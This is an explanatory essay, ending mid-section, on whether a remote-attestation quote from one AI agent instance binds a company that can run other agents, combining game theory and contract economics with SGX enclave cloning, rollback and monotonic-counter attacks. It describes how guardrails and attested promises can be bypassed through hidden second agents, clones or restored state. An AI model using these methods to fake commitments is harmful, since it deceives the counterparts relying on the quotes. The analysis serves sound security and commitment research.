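# Does Attesting One Running Instance Commit a Principal Who Can Run Other Copies?

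## What attestation proves about a running program

Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party cryptographic evidence of which program it is running. Cloud providers offer it to customers who want to run sensitive work on machines they do not own. Some researchers in game theory and AI think it might also make agreements possible that promises alone would never support, if one party can show another that its software will keep the agreement.

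Suppose two companies rent machines from the same computing cluster. At peak hours each wants as much capacity as it can get, but when both take it, both their workloads run very slowly. One company, the principal, puts an AI agent in charge of its bookings. The agent's program keeps to half the cluster as long as the other company's agent does the same. The source code is public, and the agent sends the other company, its counterpart, a proof that it is running exactly this code. The counterpart verifies the proof and limits its own bookings. The principal could then start a second agent, with different code and access to the same account, and book all the remaining capacity.

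The proof would still be valid, but it concerned only one instance, a single running execution with its own memory and state. The principal can run copies, meaning other instances of the same program or a different one. This is normal for AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls easy duplication a fundamental fact about software-based AI, since it lets a developer spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. The paper also lists difficulty forming credible commitments among seven factors that can make groups of AI agents fail.

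### The dilemma and a program that escapes it

The two companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Here, cooperating means using no more than half the cluster. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the principal's first in each pair.

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
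|---|---|---|
| Principal cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Principal defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the counterpart cooperates, the principal gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the counterpart defects, the principal gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The principal does better by defecting either way, and the counterpart reasons the same way, so they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. In a repeated game, the threat of retaliation in later rounds could keep them cooperating, but a one-shot game has no later rounds.

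Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a solution in 2004, which *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) restates. Instead of choosing a move, each player submits a computer program that can read the other program's source code before returning a move. One such program compares the two texts, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, the texts match and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the texts differ, the original program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching alone, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium of this game, called a program equilibrium.

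Cooperation that depends on an exact match between programs is brittle. An extra blank line in one program breaks the match, and the two players then defect against each other even though their programs are equivalent. DiGiovanni and Clifton raise this objection to devices that respond only to the exact identity of other devices, and they build on later work by Caspar Oesterheld to get less brittle programs. Two players who both submit "always defect" are also in equilibrium, so being able to read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

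For the companies and their cluster, it matters more that the submitted program is the player's whole move in Tennenholtz's game. The same is true in DiGiovanni and Clifton's framework, where a player's strategy is a "device", a rule that takes in the other players' devices and returns an action. Everyone submits a device at the same time, the devices fix the actions, and the actions fix the payoffs. No player can step in later and choose a different action. Even a player who declines to commit does so by submitting a device that ignores the others. DiGiovanni and Clifton present this framework as an upper bound on what very transparent agents could achieve, and they say that current systems lack such abilities.

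The booking company has a program too, but it also has an account, employees and other machines. Any of these may give it an override, which is a way to act in the game without going through the attested instance. An override can invalidate the calculation that showed cooperation to be stable.

### From loading to verification

The counterpart can read the code that the principal published, but it first needs to know whether that code is what the machine has in memory. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that addresses this problem for chatbots. They were concerned that a developer might advertise a guardrail, a filter that checks what an agent does and writes, and then skip it. They ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw on Amazon's cloud and let users of the messaging service Telegram ask it for proof that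 the filter was on. The booking agent could use much the same procedure.

The operator first loads a public program into an enclave, or trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the rest. Even the operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter what is inside.

While the program loads, the platform computes a hash of it, called the measurement, which is a short string that changes if the code changes. The measurement covers only what the platform loads at this stage, and Jin and colleagues use this limit deliberately. They measure a public wrapper that contains the guardrail, and the developer's private agent enters the enclave afterwards as a secret, unmeasured input. This lets the user learn that the guardrail ran without the developer revealing its trade secrets.

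Next, the counterpart sends a newly generated random number. Without a step like this, the principal could collect a valid proof on Monday, shut the program down, and present the same proof on Friday. Jin and colleagues get a similar effect by making a new proof for every message and hashing the user's message into it, which works if nobody could have predicted the message. They also allow a lighter variant that covers only the agent's response, but this would not by itself rule out a replay.

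The program in the enclave passes the random number, with a hash of any other data it needs attested, to the platform's attestation service. The service adds the measurement and produces the quote by signing the bundle with a key that the platform protects and the operator cannot use.

To check the quote, the counterpart follows its signature through a chain of certificates back to the company that vouches for the platform, such as Intel or Amazon. It then builds the published source code, computes the measurement that code should have, and compares it with the one in the quote. Finally, it confirms that the random number and the other hashed data are correct. In Jin and colleagues' trials, the platform took about a tenth of a second to produce a quote, and the user took about five milliseconds to verify it.

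They also tried to cheat verification by altering a line of the guardrail's code in ten runs, flipping a random byte of the quote in a hundred, and changing the agent's response afterward in another hundred. Verification correctly failed every time. All three attacks tamper with the attested instance or its output, and none involves starting a second agent.

With a quote from each side, the two companies could run Tennenholtz's program almost literally. For practical purposes, two measurements match only when the programs are identical, so the companies' programs can compare measurements instead of source texts. A program cannot contain its own hash, because inserting the hash would change the program, but it can request a quote on itself and compare the measurement in that quote with the one in the other side's.

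### What a valid quote leaves open

A quote that passes these checks supports the claim that this program produced this message on genuine hardware at about this time. Each part of that claim needs some care.

"Genuine hardware" depends on trusting the vendor. Jin and colleagues say that they trust Amazon's virtualisation layer to measure code correctly and keep the signing keys safe. "This program" means only the measured part. The quote covers the rule about keeping to half the cluster if that rule is in the wrapper, but is no evidence of the rule if it is in a prompt that the principal loads afterwards. A flaw in the wrapper could even let the unmeasured agent run its own commands inside the enclave and bypass the rule, which is why Jin and colleagues suggest restricting late additions to text that the machine cannot execute. The language model behind their agent, GPT-5.1, ran outside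 the enclave. The wrapper called it over the internet, and they leave users to decide whether to trust that service.

Proof that a program ran also does not establish that the program does its job. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails in the experiments, caught 54% of the unsafe content in the test data. A developer can also study an open guardrail and find inputs that it fails to catch. For these reasons, Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their proof as a proof of safety. The booking agent has the same weakness. A public rule with a loophole in its definition of "peak hours" can be attested as easily as a sound one, and the counterpart has to read the code to find the loophole.

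The quote covers only the attested instance. It does not record how many other agents the principal is running, and the hardware could hardly supply that number, since a machine can attest to the code it runs but not to the absence of code elsewhere. A second agent is also cheap to run. Jin and colleagues paid about 19 cents an hour for a machine with an enclave and estimated that an ordinary machine able to run the same agent would cost about one cent an hour, before charges for the language model.

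A quote that identifies the agent's code also does not show whether the agent alone controls the assets, because the cluster accepts bookings from anyone who has the account's credentials. The random number shows that the program was running after the counterpart sent the number, but not that it will keep running. The principal can switch the machine off once the check is over.

These omissions do little harm to the users Jin and colleagues had in mind. Someone who asks a chatbot for financial advice wants to know whether a filter checked this particular answer, and the quote contains a hash of it. If the developer runs ten unfiltered bots elsewhere, that doesn't make this answer any worse. But the counterpart in the cluster wants to know what the other company will do, which can't be hashed.

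### Credible commitment, kernel and context

The counterpart would instead need a credible commitment, one it has good grounds to expect the principal to keep even when breaking it would benefit the principal. *Precommitments* describes a precommitment as a commitment about one's own future behaviour and notes that, if it binds at all, its maker has fewer options later. In the cluster, the principal benefits from breaking the commitment once the counterpart has held back, because the principal can then get 5 instead of 3. A credible commitment therefore has to make the 5 unavailable or attach a penalty of more than 2 to taking it.

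Contracts take the second course. A company can still physically break one, but the prospect of a lawsuit makes that expensive. *Precommitments* quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's point that the right to be sued looks like a liability once a suit arrives, but beforehand it made others willing to do business. The essay's example of the first course is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The ropes worked because they held the person who would be tempted, whereas an enclave holds a program and not the principal who would be tempted.

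*Precommitments* also borrows the philosopher David Gauthier's description of people as "translucent", meaning that others can judge their intentions better than by guessing but never with certainty. Attestation can make an instance almost fully transparent, but it doesn't make the principal's intentions any easier to judge.

Proposals for commitment between AI systems can give this difference little attention. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of an AI that makes a credible commitment by deploying subagents bound to auditable instructions. This could support a promise to cooperate if and only if the other side has made the same promise, though it could also let two parties lock in incompatible demands. The instructions bind the subagents, but whether they also bind the AI that deployed them depends on what else that AI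 can do.

A sequel to *Precommitments* distinguishes two kinds of trust that apply here, trust in the *kernel* (the verification mechanism) and trust in the *context* (the surrounding facts). In its example, a child who wants a video game promises not to play during exam week, and parent and child lock the game and the console in a safe with a time delay. The parent can test the kernel by checking the lock, the timer and the walls. But inspecting the safe can't rule out that the child will play at a friend's house or buy another console, so believing that a closed safe means no gaming also requires trust in the context.

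The kernel in the cluster consists of the enclave, the signing key and the hash comparison. The context is the belief that the company books capacity only through the attested agent. People can harden a kernel by testing it, as Jin and colleagues did with 210 tampering attempts. Confidence in a context comes from institutions, past dealings and common sense, and is seldom as firm as confidence in a tested kernel.

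The sequel also considers a monitoring app that alerts the parent whenever someone starts the game. The counterpart could similarly watch the cluster's total usage and notice the second agent's bookings, but only after they were made. In a one-shot game, it could do nothing about them by then.

Even a formally verified proof relies on context. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* describes a commitment wrapper for AI agents, with theorems verified in the proof checker Lean. The agents play the Stag Hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation is best for everyone but defection is safer for a player who doubts the others. If all agents go through the wrapper, attesting "cooperate" never does worse than attesting "defect" and sometimes does better. The proof explicitly assumes that the wrapper's information source is trustworthy, and the paper only sketches the hardware attestation. The result also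 requires all agents to go through the wrapper, and Lean cannot check whether they actually do. The booking company would meet this condition only if its second agent went through the wrapper too.

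## Why a proven instance need not bind its principal

The booking company can start its second agent after the counterpart accepts its quote. Adding this override to Tennenholtz's game shows that the quote is worth little when nothing else restrains the principal.

### The game with an override

The game now has three steps. First, each company submits a program, and they exchange quotes. Second, each program reads the other's measurement and returns a move. Third, the principal can replace its own program's move without penalty, and the counterpart learns of this only when the cluster slows down. The payoffs are still 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects.

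Suppose both companies submit Tennenholtz's program. The measurements match, so both programs return "cooperate". The principal gets 3 if it lets its program's output stand and 5 if it overrides it and defects. Defecting also yields more against a program that defects, so the principal defects whatever the two programs are.

The counterpart can work this out before it submits a program. It will get 0 if its program cooperates and 1 if its program defects, so it submits one that defects, and both companies end up with 1. This happens even if the counterpart has no override of its own. A more sophisticated program wouldn't help, because the principal's final move no longer depends on any program. Tennenholtz's program sustains cooperation by punishing a change in the other side's text, but an override doesn't change that text.

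The result holds only if the override is hidden from the counterpart and carries no penalty. If the counterpart could see the second agent's bookings before making its own, it could defect in reply. Overriding would then give the principal 1 instead of 3, so the principal would not override its program. A penalty of more than 2 would also deter it.

### How much doubt a counterpart can tolerate

Most counterparts won't know whether a principal has an override. Suppose a share *p* of principals are "bound", meaning they cannot override, and the rest can and do. A bound principal's program cooperates only with a program that cooperates in return. The counterpart has no override and must choose between a program that cooperates and one that defects.

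If the counterpart cooperates, it gets 3 from a bound principal and 0 from an overriding one, so it expects 3*p*, where *p* is the probability that the principal is bound. If it defects, a bound principal's program detects this and defects too, and an overriding principal defects regardless, so the counterpart gets 1 in both cases. It should therefore cooperate only if 3*p* is at least 1, or *p* is at least 1/3.

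This depends on the bound program being conditional. If it cooperated with everybody, a counterpart that defected would get 5 from bound principals and 1 from the others, or 1 + 4*p* on average. That is more than the 3*p* it would get by cooperating, whatever the value of *p*, so the counterpart would defect even if it were certain that the principal was bound.

The threshold also depends on how badly the counterpart does when a principal exploits it. Let *R* be the counterpart's payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* its payoff from mutual defection and *S* its payoff from cooperating with a defector. It cooperates if *p* is at least (*P* − *S*)/(*R* − *S*), which is 1/3 with the cluster's payoffs. If *S* were −5 instead of 0, the threshold would be 3/4. The principal's temptation payoff of 5 is not in the formula because it determines whether a principal with an override will use that override,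 not what the counterpart loses.

### Why the quote alone does not raise *p*

Say that *p* is 0.2 before any quotes arrive. Every bound principal can send a valid quote for the cooperative program. Every overriding principal can too, by running the same program on the same hardware and acting through another agent. Since both kinds of principal are certain to produce the quote, it can't distinguish them, and *p* is still 0.2 after it arrives. The counterpart expects 0.6 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it defects.

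Charging a fee for quotes would deter bound principals before overriding ones, although fees can sometimes deter impostors in other settings. If the quote wins the counterpart's cooperation, a bound principal gains 2, because its payoff rises from 1 to 3, while an overriding principal gains 4, because its payoff rises from 1 to 5. A fee between 2 and 4 would therefore drive away all the bound principals and none of the overriding ones.

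The counterpart needs evidence of exclusivity, meaning that only the attested instance can take the action that matters. Suppose bound principals always pass some check and overriding ones pass with probability *f*. If *p* is the share of bound principals before the check, then by Bayes's rule their share among those who pass is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is 0.2, this reaches 1/3 at *f* = 1/2, so even a check that misses half of the overriding principals would be good enough. When *p* is 0.05, the check could miss only about one in ten.

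A check can also give principals a reason to give up an override. Without a check, a principal that the counterpart trusts gets 3 if it is bound and 5 if it can override, so anyone who can keep an override will, and only those who lack one are bound. If the counterpart cooperates with everyone who passes the check and defects against everyone who fails, a bound principal still gets 3, but one with an override expects 5*f* + (1 − *f*), or 1 + 4*f*. A principal therefore does better by giving up the override whenever *f* is below one half.

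If principals could prove exclusivity, a refusal to do so would look suspicious. DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss an older result called unravelling: under a range of conditions, players who can verifiably disclose information act as if all of it were known. Unravelling can fail when disclosure is costly or when others are unsure whether a player is able to disclose. In their example of two countries close to war, one could prove its army's strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also find its weak point. A company that opens its accounts and network to show that it has no second route into the cluster runs a similar risk, so a bound principal might still refuse in order to keep a competitor from inspecting them.

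### Three conditions for a commitment

In this model, *p* is the counterpart's confidence that the program's output will be the principal's actual move. For that to be so, three things have to be true:

1. The attested instance can make the relevant move.
2. Nothing else can make it.
3. Both of these hold until the move is final.

An instance that doesn't control the move only gives advice. If an employee approves or changes the bookings that the booking agent proposes, a quote on the agent shows what the employee will read. If the agent controls the account but someone else also has the password, the principal can override it. If only the agent has the password this morning but the company can recover the account by email this afternoon, the counterpart can rely on the agent only until then. The move in the cluster isn't final until the peak hours end, because the company can book more until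 then.

When all three conditions hold, the program's output is the principal's move, and the game reduces to Tennenholtz's. The counterpart must still read the program to see whether it cooperates, and must be confident that all three conditions hold together, which is harder than being fairly confident about each. If it assigns a probability of 0.7 to control by the instance, and 0.7 to each further condition given the earlier ones, *p* is 0.343, just above the threshold of 1/3. To reach the threshold of 3/4, it would need about 0.91 for each.

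How much exclusive control the instance needs depends on what the program promises to do. The booking agent promises restraint, which any other agent with access to the account can undermine. If it had promised to make an irreversible payment, a second agent could not take the money back, but it could empty the account first. The instance would therefore need sole control of the money until it had paid, and the company's other activities wouldn't matter.

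There are also games in which one attested instance is enough, because the game is played only through it. For example, an inventor may want to sell a design to a manufacturer. The manufacturer won't pay before seeing the design, and the inventor won't show it before being paid. The manufacturer, who is the principal here, loads a public valuation program into an enclave. The program will examine the design, report only whether it is worth the asking price, and release it only in exchange for payment. It generates a key pair inside the enclave and puts the public key in its attestation quote. The inventor encrypts the design with that key so that only that instance can read it.

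The manufacturer can start as many other instances as it likes, but none of them will have the design. The inventor fears that the manufacturer will take the design without paying, and only the instance whose code the inventor has read could do that. Switching the machine off would only destroy the manufacturer's copy. The inventor still has to trust the hardware and the program, but not the manufacturer's other machines. In this example, the counterpart ensures that only one instance has the design by choosing where to send it. The counterpart in the cluster can't do this because the principal already has its account.

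### Human delegates and visible contracts

Economists have studied a similar problem with human agents. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces the use of commitment devices in games back to Thomas Schelling's work of 1956 and 1960. A player can commit to a strategy by delegating the game to an agent with irreversible instructions to play it. This description includes all three conditions: the agent makes the move, the player has handed the game over, and nobody can change the instructions.

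Under those conditions, delegation can achieve a great deal. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) let players send agents to play for them under contracts that are common knowledge. They show that every Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium of the delegation game. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if it doesn't rely on threats that a player would not want to carry out. They illustrate this with a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms each choose how much to produce.

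This result is stronger than Tennenholtz's, because his program game also has an equilibrium in which everyone defects. Mutual cooperation in the cluster is Pareto optimal, so the theorem would be good news for the two companies if its conditions held. The theorem requires the agents' instructions to be visible, and a quote can publish them at least as reliably as a company can publish an employment contract. It also requires that only the agents play the delegation game, and a quote doesn't stop the principals from playing too.

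### Hidden contracts

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that a contract outsiders cannot see does not work as a precommitment, as far as Nash equilibrium outcomes are concerned, if two things are common knowledge: that some contract solves the usual problems between principal and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone.) Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, explain that the Nash equilibrium outcomes are then the same with and without delegation, so a game with only one such equilibrium keeps its outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one, that outcome is mutual defection.

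Katz's result can apply even when a quote makes the agent's program visible. The booking company's full instructions also include whatever it has told its other agents and its employees to do, and the quote doesn't reveal those. If one of those instructions determines the final move, the counterpart is no better placed than Katz's outsiders.

Katz didn't think his conditions usually held. He showed that when they fail, a clause the parties adopted purely to share risk or provide incentives may also credibly commit the agent in its dealings with others. A manager who dislikes risk might get a mostly fixed salary and so have little reason to start a price war. A rival who knows that such salaries are normal could rely on this without reading the contract.

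A program doesn't dislike risk or effort, so this exception has little force between the company and its software. It could still apply to the company's staff. Many firms might require two people to approve new cloud credentials to prevent theft. That rule would make a quick override harder, and a counterpart could give it some weight because the firm has its own reasons for it. The rule would raise *p* a little, independently of the attestation.

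Koçkesen and Ok found another exception. In their game, the outsider can see whether a player has hired an agent, but not what the contract says. In their bargaining example, a proposer makes an offer that a responder accepts or rejects. If accepted, a low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and a high offer reverses these amounts. Rejection gives both nothing. A responder who plays for himself will accept $1 rather than nothing, so the proposer offers low.

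Now the responder can hire an agent. A "weak" contract pays the agent for accepting any offer, and a "tough" one pays her for accepting high offers and rejecting low ones. The proposer gets $1 for certain by offering high. Offering low gets him $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, so he offers low if he thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that it is weak. In one equilibrium, the proposer would suspect any agent of having a weak contract, so the responder doesn't hire one.

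Koçkesen and Ok consider this suspicion unreasonable. Suppose the agent costs $1 altogether. With a weak contract the responder would be left with nothing, when he could have had $1 without an agent. Nobody would pay for that, so a proposer who sees an agent should conclude that she has a tough contract and make a high offer. Inferring someone's plans from a costly choice they have already made is called forward induction, and in this game it makes delegation effective again without anyone seeing the contract. The example works as long as the agent costs less than $4.

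In the cluster, a counterpart cannot infer from a company's use of an enclave that the company means to keep its word. Hiring a weak agent is pointless, but if the counterpart believes the quote, the principal profits most by sending it and then overriding the attested instance. The bargaining example also depends on the responder staying out of the game. If he could step in after the agent had turned down a low offer, he would take the $1, and the proposer would expect him to. Koçkesen and Ok assume that the contract cannot be renegotiated once the game begins, and they limit their conclusion to settings where renegotiation is costly or restricted.

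### Renegotiation

Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, dropped that assumption. In his example, a firm signs a contract with its workers to keep a rival out of the market. The contract might, for instance, oblige the firm to keep producing so much that entry would be unprofitable. But if the rival enters anyway, the firm and its workers may both be better off with a different contract, and nothing stops them from signing one. The rival can foresee this, and Dewatripont found that when the firm and the workers have the same information, the contract does not deter entry.

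A contract that can be renegotiated in secret can still work as a commitment if one of the parties has private information. When a firm asks its workers to accept a cut in output, they may not know whether it is telling the truth about its situation, so a deal that would benefit both sides can fail. In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) studied two principals who publicly announce contracts with agents who have private information. The principals can always renegotiate these contracts in secret afterwards. Whether the announcement has any effect depends partly on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements, meaning that more of one makes the other side want to do more too. It also depends on how the opponent's action directly affects each principal.

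The secret renegotiation in this model is close to a hidden override, but the model does not show that a bare quote can bind the principal. The booking agent has no private information that its principal would need to bargain over, so the principal can bypass the agent without asking it for anything.

Attestation can be firmer than a labour contract in one respect. Workers can be persuaded to tear up an agreement that no longer suits them, but a program in an enclave can reject every change to its instructions, and anyone who reads the code can see that it will. Attestation is weaker in another respect, because the booking company can easily start another agent, while a firm with no other workforce has a real problem if its workers insist on the contract.

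A principal can rewrite its program as often as it likes without harm, provided it stops before it sends the quote on which the counterpart will rely. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* examines a similar case, a duopoly in which the firms' owners can renegotiate their managers' contracts until the final versions become common knowledge at the start of play. The contracts keep their strategic value, and the possible equilibria include the one that maximises the firms' joint profit.

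### Side deals

In the work on renegotiation, somebody changes the contract that the outsider was relying on, but the booking company doesn't need to change anything. *Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting* (McAfee and Schwartz, 1994) has the closest parallel to the company's second agent, in which a supplier sells to several competing firms. Each firm knows its own contract but fears that the supplier will give a competitor a better one at its expense.

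Alexander and Reiffen (1993), in *Vertical Contracts as Strategic Commitments*, consider one manufacturer and two shops, A and B. Each shop pays a fixed fee and then a wholesale price per item. The manufacturer would like to set the wholesale price high enough to stop the shops from undercutting each other, and to collect the resulting profit through the fee. But once A has paid its fee, the manufacturer can offer B a lower wholesale price in return for a higher fee. B then cuts its prices and takes customers from A, whose profit falls below the fee it has already paid. A expects this, so it won't pay the high fee. In equilibrium, the wholesale price falls to the manufacturer's own cost, and the manufacturer earns less than it would if it could commit to the higher wholesale price.

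A's contract is genuine and the manufacturer fully honors it, but the harm comes through B. The counterpart in the cluster is in the same position as A. It holds a valid quote from an agent that behaves exactly as promised, while another agent does the damage.

McAfee and Schwartz show that nondiscrimination clauses, which would entitle A to terms as good as anyone else's, generally can't prevent this opportunism, even when the competing firms are alike. To commit fully, the supplier would need contracts that cover everything and are made public at the start. McAfee and Schwartz suggest that suppliers use cruder devices instead, which could explain why exclusive arrangements are so widespread and why franchise contracts are so uniform and seldom change. For a principal with many agents, the equivalent of complete public contracts would be a quote from every agent, plus proof that the list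 was complete. Giving one instance sole control of the move is cruder, but the principal would have much less to prove.

A written promise of exclusivity isn't enough either. Alexander and Reiffen define a strategic commitment as a contract that is both observable and enforceable. It is self-enforcing if the manufacturer never gains from a deviation. Otherwise, an injured shop must be able to recognise the harm and take the case to a third party that can verify the deviation and impose a sanction. In the case law they examined, contracts that set minimum retail prices had not met this requirement, and neither had many contracts for exclusive sales territories. The cluster agreement isn't self-enforcing, because the principal gains 2 by breaking it, so an announcement that only the attested agent will make bookings would need some means of enforcement.

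### Commitments that the other side sees imperfectly

So far the counterpart has seen the attested program perfectly and nothing else. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in how the counterpart observes a commitment can eliminate the advantage of committing first.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give a small example, with the first mover's payoff first in each pair.

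| | Second mover plays S | Second mover plays C |
|---|---|---|
| First mover plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| First mover plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the players move at the same time, the first mover does better with C whatever the second mover does, so she also plays C and he gets 3.20. If he can commit to S and she sees the commitment, her best choice is also S, and he gets 4.80, which is 1.60 more than without the commitment.

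Now suppose the second mover sees a signal that is wrong one time in a hundred. If she is certain that he will play S, she will treat a signal that shows C as an error and play S anyway. But then he can switch to C and get 6.40, so he can't always play S in equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, both play C, just as they would if she could see nothing.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players randomise. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small. In Huck and Müller's example with 1% noise, the first mover plays S 99% of the time. A signal of C is then equally likely to be an error or a real C, and the second mover, who is indifferent, responds with S about 49% of the time. That is just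 enough to keep the first mover indifferent as well. He gets about 4.78, so the noise has cost him almost nothing. Because he does sometimes play C, she has a reason to pay attention.

Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on economics students in Berlin, with 20 first movers at each noise level and a new opponent in every round. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 committed to S in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. The experiment was small, but the trend goes against Bagwell. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, also showed in theory that small noise in generic games always leaves at least one of the original subgame-perfect outcomes approximately in place. But Schlag (2001) analysed the noisy game under many evolutionary and learning processes and reported that almost all of them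 admit the equilibrium with no first-mover advantage.

This dispute hardly matters for the attested program itself, because a counterpart that checks a signature and a hash will very seldom mistake one program for another. But the quote looks the same whether or not the principal will override that program, so it predicts the final move no better than a coin toss. Van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium doesn't exist with that much noise. In the example above, it exists only if the signal is wrong at most a quarter of the time.

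Their argument with Bagwell applies to evidence of exclusivity. Suppose an auditor reports whether each principal in the cluster has an override, and is wrong 1% of the time in either direction. If the counterpart were sure that every principal was bound, it would dismiss any report of an override as a mistake, and principals could safely keep their overrides. The payoffs instead give a mixed equilibrium, in which about 2% of principals keep an override and the counterpart still cooperates after roughly half of the reports of one. The problem goes away if the auditor never accuses a bound principal by mistake, because the counterpart then has no reason to ignore a report of an override.

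## Duplicate instances, restored states and monotonic counters

So far, the principal has got around its attested agent by using a second agent with different code. It can also misuse the program that the counterpart approved, by running two instances at once or by restarting it from an old file so that it loses its record of a promise. In both cases, every quote is valid and every instance follows the published rules.

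Suppose the booking company has a block of machines in another data centre that it doesn't need on Friday night. Its agent may promise the block to one other company, which in return stays off the shared cluster that night. The agent's public program keeps a number, "promises left", which starts at one. When a company asks for the block, the program checks that the number is one, reduces it to zero and signs a promise. Anyone who reads the code can see that it will never sign a second promise. A film studio and a weather service both want the block, and the booking company would like both of them off the cluster.

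### Why two enclaves can look identical

Researchers have studied this problem mainly on SGX (Software Guard Extensions), the enclave technology in Intel's server processors. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) explains that an SGX quote reports two identities, the program's measurement and the identity of its developer. Two instances of the same program share both.

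An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so a program must save any data it needs later to disk. SGX lets the program "seal" the file by encrypting it with a key that the processor derives from a secret in the machine and one of the enclave's two identities. Two instances of the same program on the same machine get the same sealing key, so each can open the other's files. An instance on a different machine gets a different key and cannot open them.

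It would be hard to design this differently, because a restarted program is a new instance. If the key belonged to one instance only, the booking agent couldn't read its own records after a power cut. Whether an honest operator restarts a crashed program or a dishonest one starts a second copy, the processor receives the same key request from a new enclave with the same measurement as the original. Briongos and colleagues note that Intel acknowledges it has no mechanism to tell such instances apart.

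SGX stops the operator from copying the memory of a running enclave, so a clone (a second instance with the same measurement) has to start from the program and whatever saved file the operator supplies. The operator can start as many clones as the machine has room for.

### How one promise becomes two

The booking company starts two instances of its agent, each with one promise left, and connects the studio to one and the weather service to the other. Both customers check their attestation quotes and find the right program. Each instance then reduces its own count of remaining promises to zero and signs a promise. On Friday night, both customers have given up the cluster in exchange for the same block of machines.

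The company can get the same result from a single instance by rolling it back. It keeps a copy of the agent's saved file from before the first promise. After the agent makes that promise to the studio, the company stops the agent and restarts it with the old copy, and the agent offers the block to the weather service. Sealing prevents the company from reading or editing the file, but the old copy is authentic and contains no sign that a newer one exists.

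Security researchers call both of these forking attacks, because the program's history splits into branches and each party sees only one of them. The random number that the studio sends with its request doesn't reveal the attack, because the studio's instance really is running now. The studio and the weather service could discover it by comparing their promises. Briongos and colleagues accept this solution where clients trust each other and share what they have seen. But the studio would have to know that the weather service was also a customer, which only the booking company knows.

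*Seamless Provisioning and Decommissioning of Trusted Execution Environment-based Applications in the Cloud*, by Soriente, Karame and colleagues, describes a login service that allows three password attempts per account. An attacker who can start ten instances gets thirty attempts. The booking agent's original promise to use no more than half the cluster can fail in the same way. If each instance counts only its own bookings, two instances can each book half the cluster and together take all of it. To keep the promise, the program would have to look up the account's total usage before every booking.

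Cloning does less damage to a rule that applies to each message separately, such as a chatbot's filter, because every clone applies it too.

### What a counter catches and what it misses

The usual defence against old files is a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that a program can increase but nobody can decrease. Say the counter is at 7 and the agent's saved file reads "one promise left, counter 7". When the studio asks for the block, the agent takes these steps:

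1. It increases the counter to 8.
2. It saves a new file that reads "no promises left, counter 8".
3. It sends the signed promise.

Whenever the agent restarts, it compares the number in its file with the counter and stops if they differ. If the company restores the old file, the file contains 7 and the counter is at 8, so the agent stops.

The order of the steps matters because if the agent sent the promise first, the company could cut the power before the counter went up and restart the agent from a file that still matched the counter. In the order above, a power cut between the first two steps leaves the file at 7 and the counter at 8. The agent then refuses to restart, which is inconvenient for an honest company but prevents a second promise.

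Two clones can pass the same check because the agent compares its file with the counter when it starts. The company starts both while the counter is at 7 and gives them the same file, so both pass. The studio's instance then increases the counter to 8, and the weather service's instance increases it to 9. If each reads the counter only after both have increased it, each saves a file marked 9, and either file will pass the check at the next restart. By then both instances have already made their promises.

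This works only if the instances overlap. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2023) point out in *No Forking Way* that a second instance that starts after the first has saved its new state must load that state, so in the example it would find no promises left.

Briongos and colleagues' test case was BI-SGX, an open-source service that computes on private data. It stores each item under an index number, and other researchers had found that a dishonest server could answer a request for one item with a different item. Those researchers proposed using a counter to assign the index numbers and sealing each number together with its data. Briongos and colleagues built this repaired version, ran two instances of it, and got two different items with the same number, so the server could again choose which one to return. They demonstrated the flaw by synchronising the two instances by hand, and did not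 attack a live service. The developers agreed to consider cloning in later releases.

BI-SGX increments the counter and reads it in two steps. A stricter program would get the new value from the increment itself and continue only if it was exactly one higher than the value in its file. The weather service's instance would then get 9 instead of 8 and stop. This check works only if both instances use the same counter. A program that creates a new counter the first time it runs would need other protection at that point, since each clone could create its own.

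### How often designs leave the gap open

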